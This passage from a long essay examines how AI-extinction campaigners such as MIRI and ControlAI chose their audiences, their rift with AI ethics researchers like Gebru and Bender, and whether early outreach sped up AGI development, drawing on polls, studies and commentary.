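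MIRI therefore did not need to persuade people that AI could be dangerous, but it has to persuade them to put extinction ahead of jobs and electricity bills when they vote. It also wants to stop frontier development, while most people in the CBS News poll wanted only to slow AI down. These polls do not show what the public would have said in 2010, before people had chatbots, when the danger would have sounded much more like science fiction.

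### ControlAI and the argument over respectability

Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that safety organisations needlessly made persuasion into a problem. He is judging his own work, since he devised the campaign that the non-profit ControlAI runs among legislators. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as a co-founder of the AI safety start-up Conjecture and an adviser to ControlAI.

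He divides political work into four steps: getting attention, giving information, persuading people to care, and finding something for them to do. ControlAI buys advertisements to reach the public. It also sends politicians unsolicited emails, then briefs them in person. Most of these politicians had never heard of AGI or the risk of extinction. He says that once they had, persuading them was "literally the easiest step", because legislators also want to stay alive. Action is harder, since a single legislator has little power.

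Policy experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation, and some advised it to stick to current issues. In just over a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated extinction risk and a possible moratorium on superintelligence, and Alfour credits the campaign with both debates.

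A critic replied under Alfour's essay that only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest were in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic searched for statements by five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. A motion about chatbots that pose as friends and therapists had attracted 33 signatures in the Commons, which suggests that many MPs will sign something critical of AI. Another commenter said that signing a vague statement is different from passing a law that stops companies making a great deal of money, because legislators would have to believe the underlying argument to pass the law.

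The signatures refute the experts' prediction that politicians would not listen, but they do not show that a law will follow. Alfour says ControlAI is only now moving to action.

Alfour blames the late start on what he calls the Spectre, the community's habit of always finding a respectable alternative to telling people about extinction. An investor who fears AI can put money into Anthropic, and an engineer can join a company's safety team or, if worried about conflicts of interest, an independent evaluator. A policy specialist can work for a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to politicians. Each choice is defensible, but he thinks that together they left the public uninformed for ten years while the companies got ahead. MIRI similarly complained in 2024 that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but watered the message down in public.

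Some of this silence may have reflected a sincere belief that the risk was low. In the 2023 discussion on LessWrong, someone who worked on AI policy in Washington guessed that colleagues there put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent or more among the forum's readers. People who think catastrophe is unlikely can reasonably spend most of their time on other problems, but anyone who believes the chance is one in ten has good reason to tell a legislator.

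Alfour's critic also defended the cautious groups, arguing that more money for Britain's AI Security Institute and better tests of dangerous models might do more good than demanding an immediate moratorium. Nobody has yet shown which works better. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that the community's greatest strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He fears that a badly run popular movement would lose both. Crowds rally for bans on new data centres or for child safety laws, which may be poor policy, and the movement could stop making demands about extinction altogether.

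ControlAI's history supports part of Leicht's worry. It began with short campaigns on several issues, including deepfakes, partly to get funding. Oliver Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone. He says ControlAI's results were still unclear after it raised money to concentrate on extinction, and improved noticeably only when it dropped traditional methods and began telling lawmakers about the danger directly. He and Leicht both want extinction to remain the central concern, but they disagree about whether people without technical knowledge will help once they hear about the risk.

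### Protests and the attack on Altman's house

Public concern about AI has produced few protesters. In late 2025, 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. In March 2026, a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office. Transformer describes them as mostly men and nearly all white. One sign played on the board's 2023 complaint that Altman had not been "consistently candid", a joke few passers-by would have understood. The speakers included Soares, although MIRI does not fund protests, and Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI.

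About three weeks later, on 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. According to *Transformer*, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' home addresses in his backpack. He had written online about the risk of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over two years. PauseAI condemned all violence, including the attack, which many people on social media cheered.

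*Transformer* suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because the community sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action. A single suspect's case is weak evidence for this, especially since he had already found an organised, peaceful group. The cheering is better evidence, because much of it seems to have come from people who resented billionaires and had little interest in superintelligence, and a coalition might have given them a more useful outlet for their anger.

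Campaigners can also encourage violence by accident. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman, the producer whom the *TIME* essay had converted, and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction was to go to the AI laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words. But *Transformer* points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

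Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, wants protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He thinks the harms in all these areas come from the unaccountable power of a few investors and executives. One reader of Transformer feared that such protests would make AI safety a left-wing cause, with no influence over a Republican government. Another argued that an AI that escapes control is a different problem from unemployment, and that the organisers' rule of putting the worst-affected people first gives no guidance when everyone would die. The first reader's worry already has some basis, since about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

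### Elite help and an insider's reputation

Rich donors have paid for most of MIRI's public campaign. MIRI received $1.8 million from about 350 people in its first fundraiser in six years, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The 350 donors supplied about a ninth of the total. Moskovitz gave more than the $7.1 million MIRI expected to spend in 2025.

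The community's famous converts also helped. Alfour shows lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction more often than any other document, because company heads and leading scientists signed it. Bourgon lists the same statement, along with Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, among the events that persuaded MIRI to address a wider audience. But this help depends on the signatories, and Alfour complains that they have spoken less plainly since.

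The campaigners also inherited the community's reputation. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 of the community's own specialists, who discussed its mistakes. *Transformer* reports that their main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity. One interviewee, Daniel Filan of METR, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong.

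Effective altruism also caused trouble. A former Biden official told Politico that people in Silicon Valley see its members as slightly to the right of the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". In the 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant thought the collapse of FTX had badly damaged the community's credibility with journalists and officials, though most of the public had never linked FTX to the community. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to explain AI safety, says that elsewhere people mostly ask, "Who are you guys?"

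Outsiders who try to join are not always welcome. One reader of *Transformer* described people who take the courses, write, volunteer and finally get hired, then find a culture that treats them as intellectually inferior. Another said that newcomers who do not share the community's pessimism are made to feel crazy.

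## The rift with AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers might have been the community's allies against the AI companies. They study the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and many had criticised technology companies for years before MIRI turned to campaigning. But several of the best known came to see the people warning about extinction as part of the problem, partly because those people took money from technology billionaires.

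### From Crawford's essay to the pause letter

Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft's research division, made most of the lasting complaints in a June 2016 *New York Times* essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and she called the "hand-wringing" a distraction from the sexism and racism that developers were already building into software. One of her examples was a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she said the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an "artificially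 intelligent apex predator".

Musk had given $10 million for safety research about 18 months earlier, so donors' money was part of the quarrel from the start. The research itself caused less friction. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on accidents by Amodei, Olah and their colleagues, came out the same month. It listed fairness and privacy as related subjects and left them to others.

In 2018 the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed what AI ethics research could achieve. They tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The companies improved their software soon afterwards. The method worked because the harm already existed, researchers could measure it, and a particular company was responsible.

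By 2020 Gebru helped lead Google's ethical AI team. She wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models with her colleague Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. They argued that such a model is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together by probability without understanding them and repeats the prejudices in its training text. According to TIME, Gebru lost her job after she refused Google's demand to take her name off the paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

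The early AI risk community had no part in that dispute, but it probably deepened the community's later rift with AI ethics researchers. Google had pushed out Gebru, a critic of large language models, in the same year that safety-minded researchers at OpenAI helped build GPT-3. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. In November 2022, weeks after FTX collapsed, she published an essay in *Wired* titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'".

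Four months later the two sides clashed over the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked for a six-month pause. The letter warns of "profound risks to society and humanity" and lists the stochastic parrots paper first among its evidence. But it also calls the new systems "ever more powerful digital minds", and Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and McMillan-Major had written their paper partly to stop people from talking about language models that way.

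The four replied within days. In their statement, published by DAIR (2023), they wrote that the builders of a system, not the system itself, are accountable, and that talk of digital minds hides those builders. They called longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, a dangerous ideology. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not decide what to build, but did not want academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley" to decide either. They wanted a say for gig workers, for artists whose work companies had taken, and for people traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. They also noted that a footnote in the letter gives eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects, although eugenics has already done great harm.

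The four researchers went too far in saying that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and they wanted liability for damage and watermarks on synthetic media. The researchers had recommended watermarks themselves, as they acknowledged. But the letter contains nothing about discrimination, data labelers or artists.

In Reuters's *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that Musk's foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021,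 more than any other donor the institute listed. The list evidently left out Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency donation, which was worth many times as much.

### The TESCREAL label

Gebru went on to trace where the wish to build AGI came from. She worked with Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once been a longtermist. They coined a name for the beliefs they held responsible, and DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out the acronym:

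- *Transhumanism*
- *Extropianism*, an optimistic version of transhumanism, which gave the Extropians mailing list its name
- *Singularitarianism*, the belief that superhuman machines are coming and that people should work to make their arrival go well
- *Cosmism*, the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe
- *Rationalism*, here meaning the community around LessWrong
- *Effective altruism*
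- *Longtermism*

At an event that Truthdig recorded as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that the acronym was useful because spelling out every person's ties to the movements had become unmanageable in the paper, and that Bostrom alone had ties to several. Gebru said she had mainly wanted to examine the link with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

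Gebru and Torres published the paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that much of the drive towards AGI rests on values inherited from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. According to the abstract (reproduced by Synapse Social), they also accuse AGI's promoters of using the language of safety and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They advise researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, rather than a machine meant to do everything.

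Part of this genealogy is sound, since the Extropians list shared people and readers with LessWrong and effective altruism. The best evidence for the darker part came in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he completely repudiated it.

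In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes the beliefs grouped under that label as only loosely connected and doubts that the label explains much. Brennan wrote the essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy has supported. Defenders of the label can answer that it describes ideologies, not individuals. Globaia notes in a summary that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas.

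The label has a mixed record in explaining who tries to build AGI. It fits Legg and Altman fairly well, but Hassabis never belonged to the Singularity crowd, and LeCun worked towards human-level AI while mocking fears of it. The label also covers people who now want opposite things, such as Thiel and Yudkowsky. An idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Even if every early transhumanist had been a eugenicist, engineers would still need to know whether a powerful machine will accept correction.

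### Money, advertising, distraction and sameness

Critics most often object that billionaires' money set the agenda. Donors supplied nearly all the early funding for work on AGI's dangers. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott studied effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found ambitions to direct research and redraw the boundaries of expertise. They add that effective altruists themselves contest these ambitions.

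How far the donors succeeded depends on which research is counted. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, found by searching two academic indexes in November 2023, and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails on distorted pictures. The smallest of the eight groups covered undesirable behaviour, including the early community's questions about whether a machine would let people correct it and what it might do if it could rewrite its own code. So the donors did not capture academic safety research. But the review left out LessWrong and most unreviewed papers, where researchers who depend on the donors often publish.

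The ideas also came before most of the money. Tallinn and Karnofsky both knew Yudkowsky's argument before they paid for work on it, and donors funded staff, fellowships and offices to support that work. Some donors also funded criticism of their own views. In 2022, FTX's fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who substantially changed its views on AI risk, although its own staff and advisers would have had a large say in what counted as a good argument.

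Critics also commonly charge that talk of extinction advertises AI. If they mean that companies invented the danger to sell AI, the charge is hard to reconcile with how often technology executives have dismissed the danger, and warnings of mass death also attract regulators.

The reply to the pause letter argues that describing a program as a powerful mind encourages people to trust it too much, whatever the speaker intends. This more modest criticism is harder to dismiss. Sincere warnings can also attract investors, as Hassabis's warning to Musk did, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

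In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller describe the charge of distraction as the claim that focusing on far-off risks takes scarce talent, money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, who must then wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. They cite Gebru's *Wired* essay as an example.

Longtermism makes the worry worse because it gives those who accept its reasoning a standing reason to put present harms second. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines it as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, so that a change in the probability of extinction can count for more than building a hospital. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 million billion people could live in the future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in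 a million is then worth 10 billion lives on average, far more than any hospital could save.

But most people who fear AI do not need that calculation to justify their concern. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next few decades expects an average loss of about 800 million people who are already alive. The main disagreement is then over whether 10 per cent is a reasonable estimate or, as Gebru and her co-authors think, a fantasy about systems that do not work as advertised.

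The claim that concern about AI catastrophe takes attention and money away from present harms can be partly tested. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is evidence against a trade-off in readers' minds, though front pages and ministers' schedules have less room. Philanthropy for catastrophic risk probably diverted little money from work on present harms, because donors such as Moskovitz would more likely have given the money to malaria nets than to research on biased software.

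The charge is strongest on policy, where Roytburg and Miller think the rift harms both sides. They complain that the international AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio largely neglects bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics ignore catastrophe. They are too hard on Bengio's report, which has sections on bias, privacy and copyright. However, the one-sentence statement on extinction that company heads signed in May 2023 mentions none of these subjects. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, so it gave many prominent people a way to discuss AI's dangers without mentioning its present victims.

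The remaining objection is that the people worried about extinction are too alike. *Panic and Privilege*, an essay published by the Computer History Museum, mockingly attributes the alarm to white men who had always been "the smartest one on the block" and could not bear a rival. The description is partly true. About 71 per cent of respondents to the 2020 survey of effective altruists were men, and about 76 per cent were white. Similar people can share blind spots, which may be why the community said so little about the workers who filter AI's output.

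The objection cannot show that the argument about extinction is wrong, and Hinton and Bengio came to that argument from outside the community. AI ethics is also narrow. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) recruited researchers from both fields, and 91 per cent of the sample were in North America or Europe.

### How much patronage explains

Billionaire donors may not fully explain the rift. Bo and colleagues point out that similar tensions between technical and social researchers have arisen in health computing and environmental science. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. The 32 technical researchers in the survey tended to value studies of people less than the others did, and worked across disciplines less often. One interviewee complained of colleagues obsessed with reducing everything to a single score. Most of the participants came through a conference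 meant to bring the two fields together, so researchers who avoid such meetings may be further apart.

Researchers in the two disciplines also ask different questions about the same machine. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), describes the quarrel as one between functionalists and constructivists. Functionalists judge a system by what it does, whatever it is made of, so they can ask whether a language model has goals. Constructivists think meaning arises among people and institutions, so they ask who built the model, whose values went into it and who is harmed by its mistakes. The four researchers who answered the pause letter were asking constructivist questions, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a machine whose builders have lost control of it.

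Values, race and gender probably added to the hostility. AI ethics researchers want fairness for groups that technology has harmed, while effective altruists try to count everyone's welfare impartially. Several of the leading critics were women, and Gebru and Buolamwini are black women who had documented how poorly software worked for people like them. These critics were arguing with a movement of mostly white men, who had easier access to billionaires and prime ministers.

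Three studies describe the separation. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group of experts who share moral convictions and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They traced effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety through careers advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the policy centre that hosted some of the researchers, says the community's members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which ensures they will keep influencing debates about AI. The study describes the community in detail but uses no statistics. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study cannot show whether AI ethics researchers agree with one another less than people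 in AI safety do.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among AI safety and ethics researchers took place within one field. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by counting its keywords, and each author by their papers.

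The 83 per cent figure seems to leave out authors who had published on both subjects, and they made up 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were within their own field. All three percentages fit together if, among every 100 collaborations, 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each, which leaves none for authors who had published on both. If the remaining authors had chosen partners at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field, so 83 per cent shows a real preference, but only among the half of researchers who had kept to one subject.

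Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. This is weak evidence of a rift, because the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The distance between the fields is better evidence. Chains of five co-authorships or fewer linked 16.9 per cent of pairs from opposite fields, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling.

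Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety researchers treat each other's fields in their papers. They gathered 3,555 papers up to July 2025, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety laboratories, individual researchers and an earlier collection. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They used the two scores to sort the papers into four groups.

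| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Little engagement, little combination | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Some combination, little engagement | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Both engagement and combination | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Engagement to reject the other side | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the 32 papers that attacked the other field, 26 came from AI ethics. Ethics researchers were therefore more than four times as likely to attack, but attacks were rare on both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the first group as people who deliberately refuse to engage. Their scores cannot show refusal, because a paper about blurred photographs may have no reason to mention the other field. They checked 272 of the scores themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and sometimes revised their own judgements, so the final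 figure is less independent than it looks.

The two studies of published papers miss most of the quarrel, which took place in newspapers, in open letters and on Twitter. Neither recorded who paid for the research, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say funding may be among the main causes of confrontation. Kasirzadeh has ties to technology funders, as someone who also works at Google DeepMind and had a grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bo and colleagues asked researchers whether they were short of money, which does not show whether the source of the money matters.

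Someone could test the effect of patronage by counting how often researchers funded by Coefficient Giving or Tallinn's fund work with ethicists, and comparing them with government-funded researchers who have the same training. Without that test, the most likely explanation is that most of the two sides' papers would have stayed separate anyway because they came from different disciplines, while patronage gave critics a reason to distrust the motives behind the safety research. Ethics researchers also depended on rich institutions. Crawford worked for Microsoft, Gebru worked for Google, and Gebru's institute relied on foundations. The two sides differed partly in the scale of this support, and partly in that AI safety's donors also held shares in the companies building AI.

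### Joint work in 2025 and 2026

The most visible meeting place is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Stuart Russell helped to found and which held its first conference in February 2025. Bo and colleagues chose it for recruiting because it attracts many technical safety researchers, unlike the main ethics conferences. Roytburg and Miller also welcome it, but note that its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

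The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, which would remove the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics. By that definition, Buolamwini and Gebru were doing safety research in 2018. But people would still have to decide how to divide a budget between auditing face recognition and studying machines that resist shutdown.

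Some researchers already work on problems that both fields share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that seriously combined the two, and about 30 per cent of these dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the papers that ignored the other side. A typical one examines a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, and discusses whose preferences the trainers should use. Other papers show why the fields need to share findings. Methods for making language models less toxic, for example, have made them work worse for marginalised groups. The fields overlap much less on technical subjects. None of the 59 papers dealt with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the large group that ignored the other side did.

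Campaigners have also moved closer to the ethicists' language. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, jointly proposed American laws against both present and future harms. The institute's 2025 statement, which has gathered more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In March 2026 the institute published a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warns against replacing people with machines and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". Gebru and her co-authors had criticized the 2023 pause letter for leaving out the concentration of power.

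Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one side can borrow the other's concerns as cover without changing its methods or priorities. An ethicist might therefore judge the declaration by whether data labellers and gig workers get a say in what the campaign asks for. The two sides' demands on AGI have become nearly the same, because Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build it and MIRI wants governments to stop them. They also agree about what is wrong with the companies. The papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined on races between developers mostly agree that competition weakens safety precautions, and differ mainly over whether companies and states can make enforceable promises to cooperate.

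## Whether another audience would have changed the outcome

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen suggested that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI might have been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI in general. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relayed this suggestion in a 2021 interview. He had seen effective altruists give the possibility little attention, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly bad.

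The suggestion fits OpenAI better than DeepMind. Effective altruism was only taking shape in 2010, so its members' worries cannot have produced DeepMind, which met its first investor that August. The Singularity Institute and its conference are better candidates. But even if the Institute helped create both companies, it might have had the same effect by talking to professors or voters, or it might have had no better option.

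### Ngo's case against courting prestige

In 2026, Richard Ngo made the fullest case against the choice of audience. He thinks the community spent too much effort winning over sceptics, first in Silicon Valley, then among machine learning researchers and finally in the US government, with mostly regrettable results. In his view, the hope that successful founders would make capable allies failed quickly, as famous founders discussed AGI less sensibly than many anonymous commenters on LessWrong. Musk and Altman then responded to the danger by launching OpenAI, and Ngo considers its original plan for open AGI close to the opposite of what the early rationalists wanted. He used to blame Silicon Valley's habit of acting fast, but he now thinks the founders wanted power and strongly blames them.

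Ngo contrasts this with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which anyone could read and which gave its readers no social standing. He thinks the novel recruited far more people who could think clearly about alignment, though he gives no count. The two audiences also overlapped, since Greg Brockman belonged to a LessWrong reading group before he co-founded OpenAI. Still, someone who finishes a very long novel about reasoning has probably absorbed more of the argument than a dinner guest.

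Ngo partly excuses the earliest outreach because following prestige works well where prestige goes with competence and good character, and it takes time to find out where it doesn't. He doesn't much blame MIRI for approaching rich technologists, and he thinks that if publishing *Superintelligence* was a mistake, it was understandable.

He is harsher about the people around Open Philanthropy, who he thinks kept following prestige when they should have known better. Around the time Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, it gave the Future of Life Institute about twice as much and Stuart Russell's centre about ten times as much. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on its AI grants, said one reason he did not want to give MIRI much more was that MIRI's research "has not gained much support among AI researchers". Ngo objects that this left the decision to people who did not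 yet take the danger seriously.

Ngo calls the underlying error "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone decides that an outcome is inevitable, concludes that contributing to it makes no difference, and ends up pushing hard towards it. He thinks people should instead ask which policy they would want everyone in the field to follow.

Wei Dai thinks Ngo views the early years too favourably. The community Ngo remembers as clear-thinking had planned to build Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. If its judgement was already that poor, it might have made equally bad mistakes with a different audience.

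Another reader offered a simpler explanation than bad judgement. Making AI more powerful was much easier than making it safe, and anyone who draws attention to AGI will cause some people to race towards it. If so, perhaps no audience would have produced a much better ratio of safety work to capabilities research. This is the hardest reply for Ngo to answer, because it does not depend on anybody's motives. But audiences would still have differed, since voters cannot start AI companies.

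In *What just happened?*, Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to predict consequences on that scale. He is more confident that people who bring about the opposite of what they intended should not have great power. His main complaint would therefore still apply even if the acceleration turned out to be harmless.

### Whether AGI was already on its way

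Defenders of the early outreach often reply that the idea of AGI was already circulating. A participant in one forum debate guessed that by 2025 a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them would look much like ours. Different companies might lead, AI might be six months to a year behind, and fewer people would work on alignment. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and writers such as Kurzweil were publishing dates for human-level AI. On this view, the people who connected founders with funders sped up a process that was already under way.

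His opponent thought this treated technology as if it could only have gone one way. He pointed out that solar and nuclear power both stalled for years, although engineers knew how to build them. If Microsoft and Facebook had led the AI boom, he doubted they would have concentrated on language models.

The claim that AGI was in the air is more convincing for the idea than for its funding. Almost everyone had heard of thinking machines in 2010, but British venture capitalists were baffled when Hassabis asked them to fund an attempt to build one.

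### How much time an introduction gained

We can estimate how far an introduction brought a company forward from two quantities. Let p be the chance that no good substitute for the introduction would have turned up soon, and let D be the delay in that case. The average time gained, T, is then:

T = p × D

The table applies the formula to DeepMind's first investment, using invented inputs that an informed person could defend.

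| Assumption | p | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another backer was close at hand | 10% | 6 months | about 18 days |
| The founders would have had to search | 33% | 18 months | 6 months |
| Hardly anyone would pay before neural networks became fashionable | 80% | 2.5 years | 2 years |

Vicarious found backers within months of DeepMind, which is some evidence for the first row, while the British investors are some evidence for the last. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel, writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to Thiel and that DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended. That is a reason to choose a higher p, though Thiel was recalling a decision from many years earlier.

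The average can also mislead, because an expected delay of six months could mean a 10 per cent chance of a five-year delay or a 50 per cent chance of a one-year delay. In the first case, the introduction most probably changed nothing, but there is a small chance it changed a great deal.

Starting a company earlier also does not necessarily bring AGI forward by the same amount. If rivals would have made most of the same discoveries, bringing DeepMind forward by six months might bring AGI forward by a tenth of that, or 18 days. If DeepMind's example drew others into the field, as it did with Musk, the fraction could be much larger. With a tenth for the first row and a half for the last, AGI arrives between about two days and a year earlier. The evidence does not settle any of these inputs, so people can disagree about Nielsen's suggestion without making an arithmetic error.

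### Professors first

If the Institute had courted professors first, it would have needed a respected computer scientist to make its case years before Russell did. Russell himself may have been persuadable, since his textbook mentioned Friendly AI in 2009. The Institute would also have needed problems that students could work on, and some of these did not depend on modern AI. Russell's group published the off-switch game in 2017, for example, but its mathematics is elementary enough that someone could have written it down ten years earlier.

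Money was a harder limit. The Institute's entire 2009 budget might have paid for half a dozen doctoral students. To fund a real field, it would have needed an outside donor who trusted professors and would pay for a subject that most of them found embarrassing.

An academic field would also have brought its own habits. Ngo thinks that modern universities are good at criticising ideas and bad at producing new ones, because researchers must defend their work one paper at a time and so choose questions that fit into a paper. In machine learning, for example, reinforcement learning theorists long studied worlds small enough to list every situation in a table, because they could prove things about them. Learning theorists spent decades on models with fewer parameters than training examples, although large neural networks often have far more. Ngo suspects that convenience played a part there too,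 but he is less sure. A researcher who was a doctoral student at the time told him that people in his laboratory really believed the theory.

If Ngo is right, professors who took up AI safety in 2008 might have spent years proving theorems about simple machines that nobody would build. But MIRI, which was free from peer review, also spent years on mathematics that had little to do with the systems companies later built.

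Courting universities instead would not have kept the subject away from companies. Transformer reports that in the early 2010s, people who hoped to build highly intelligent AI for humanity's benefit went to places such as DeepMind, which offered more resources and freedom than universities did. A student whose professor convinced them that AGI was possible and important might have gone on to work at DeepMind, but would at least have heard about the dangers from someone the profession respected. The community would have moved more slowly and probably received less money from Thiel, who was not interested in a cautious academic field.

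### Voters first

A public campaign before 2015 would have needed something to ask for. Voters in 2010 could not have demanded limits on the largest AI models, because no company was training anything comparable to today's. They could have asked for research money or an official inquiry, and a government might have granted either at little expense. But the Institute still hoped to build AGI itself, so it was badly placed to ask the state to stop others from building it.

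The essayist Ben Landau-Taylor thinks a government audience is as dangerous as an audience of founders. In early 2025 he argued that the people he calls "AI Doomers" had inspired OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligence was possible and supremely powerful. He said they were now repeating the mistake by trying to convince Western governments. He wrote that for a century, whenever the US government has become convinced that a technology is that important, it has developed it for military use. He expects it to do the same with AI rather than regulate it to a halt.

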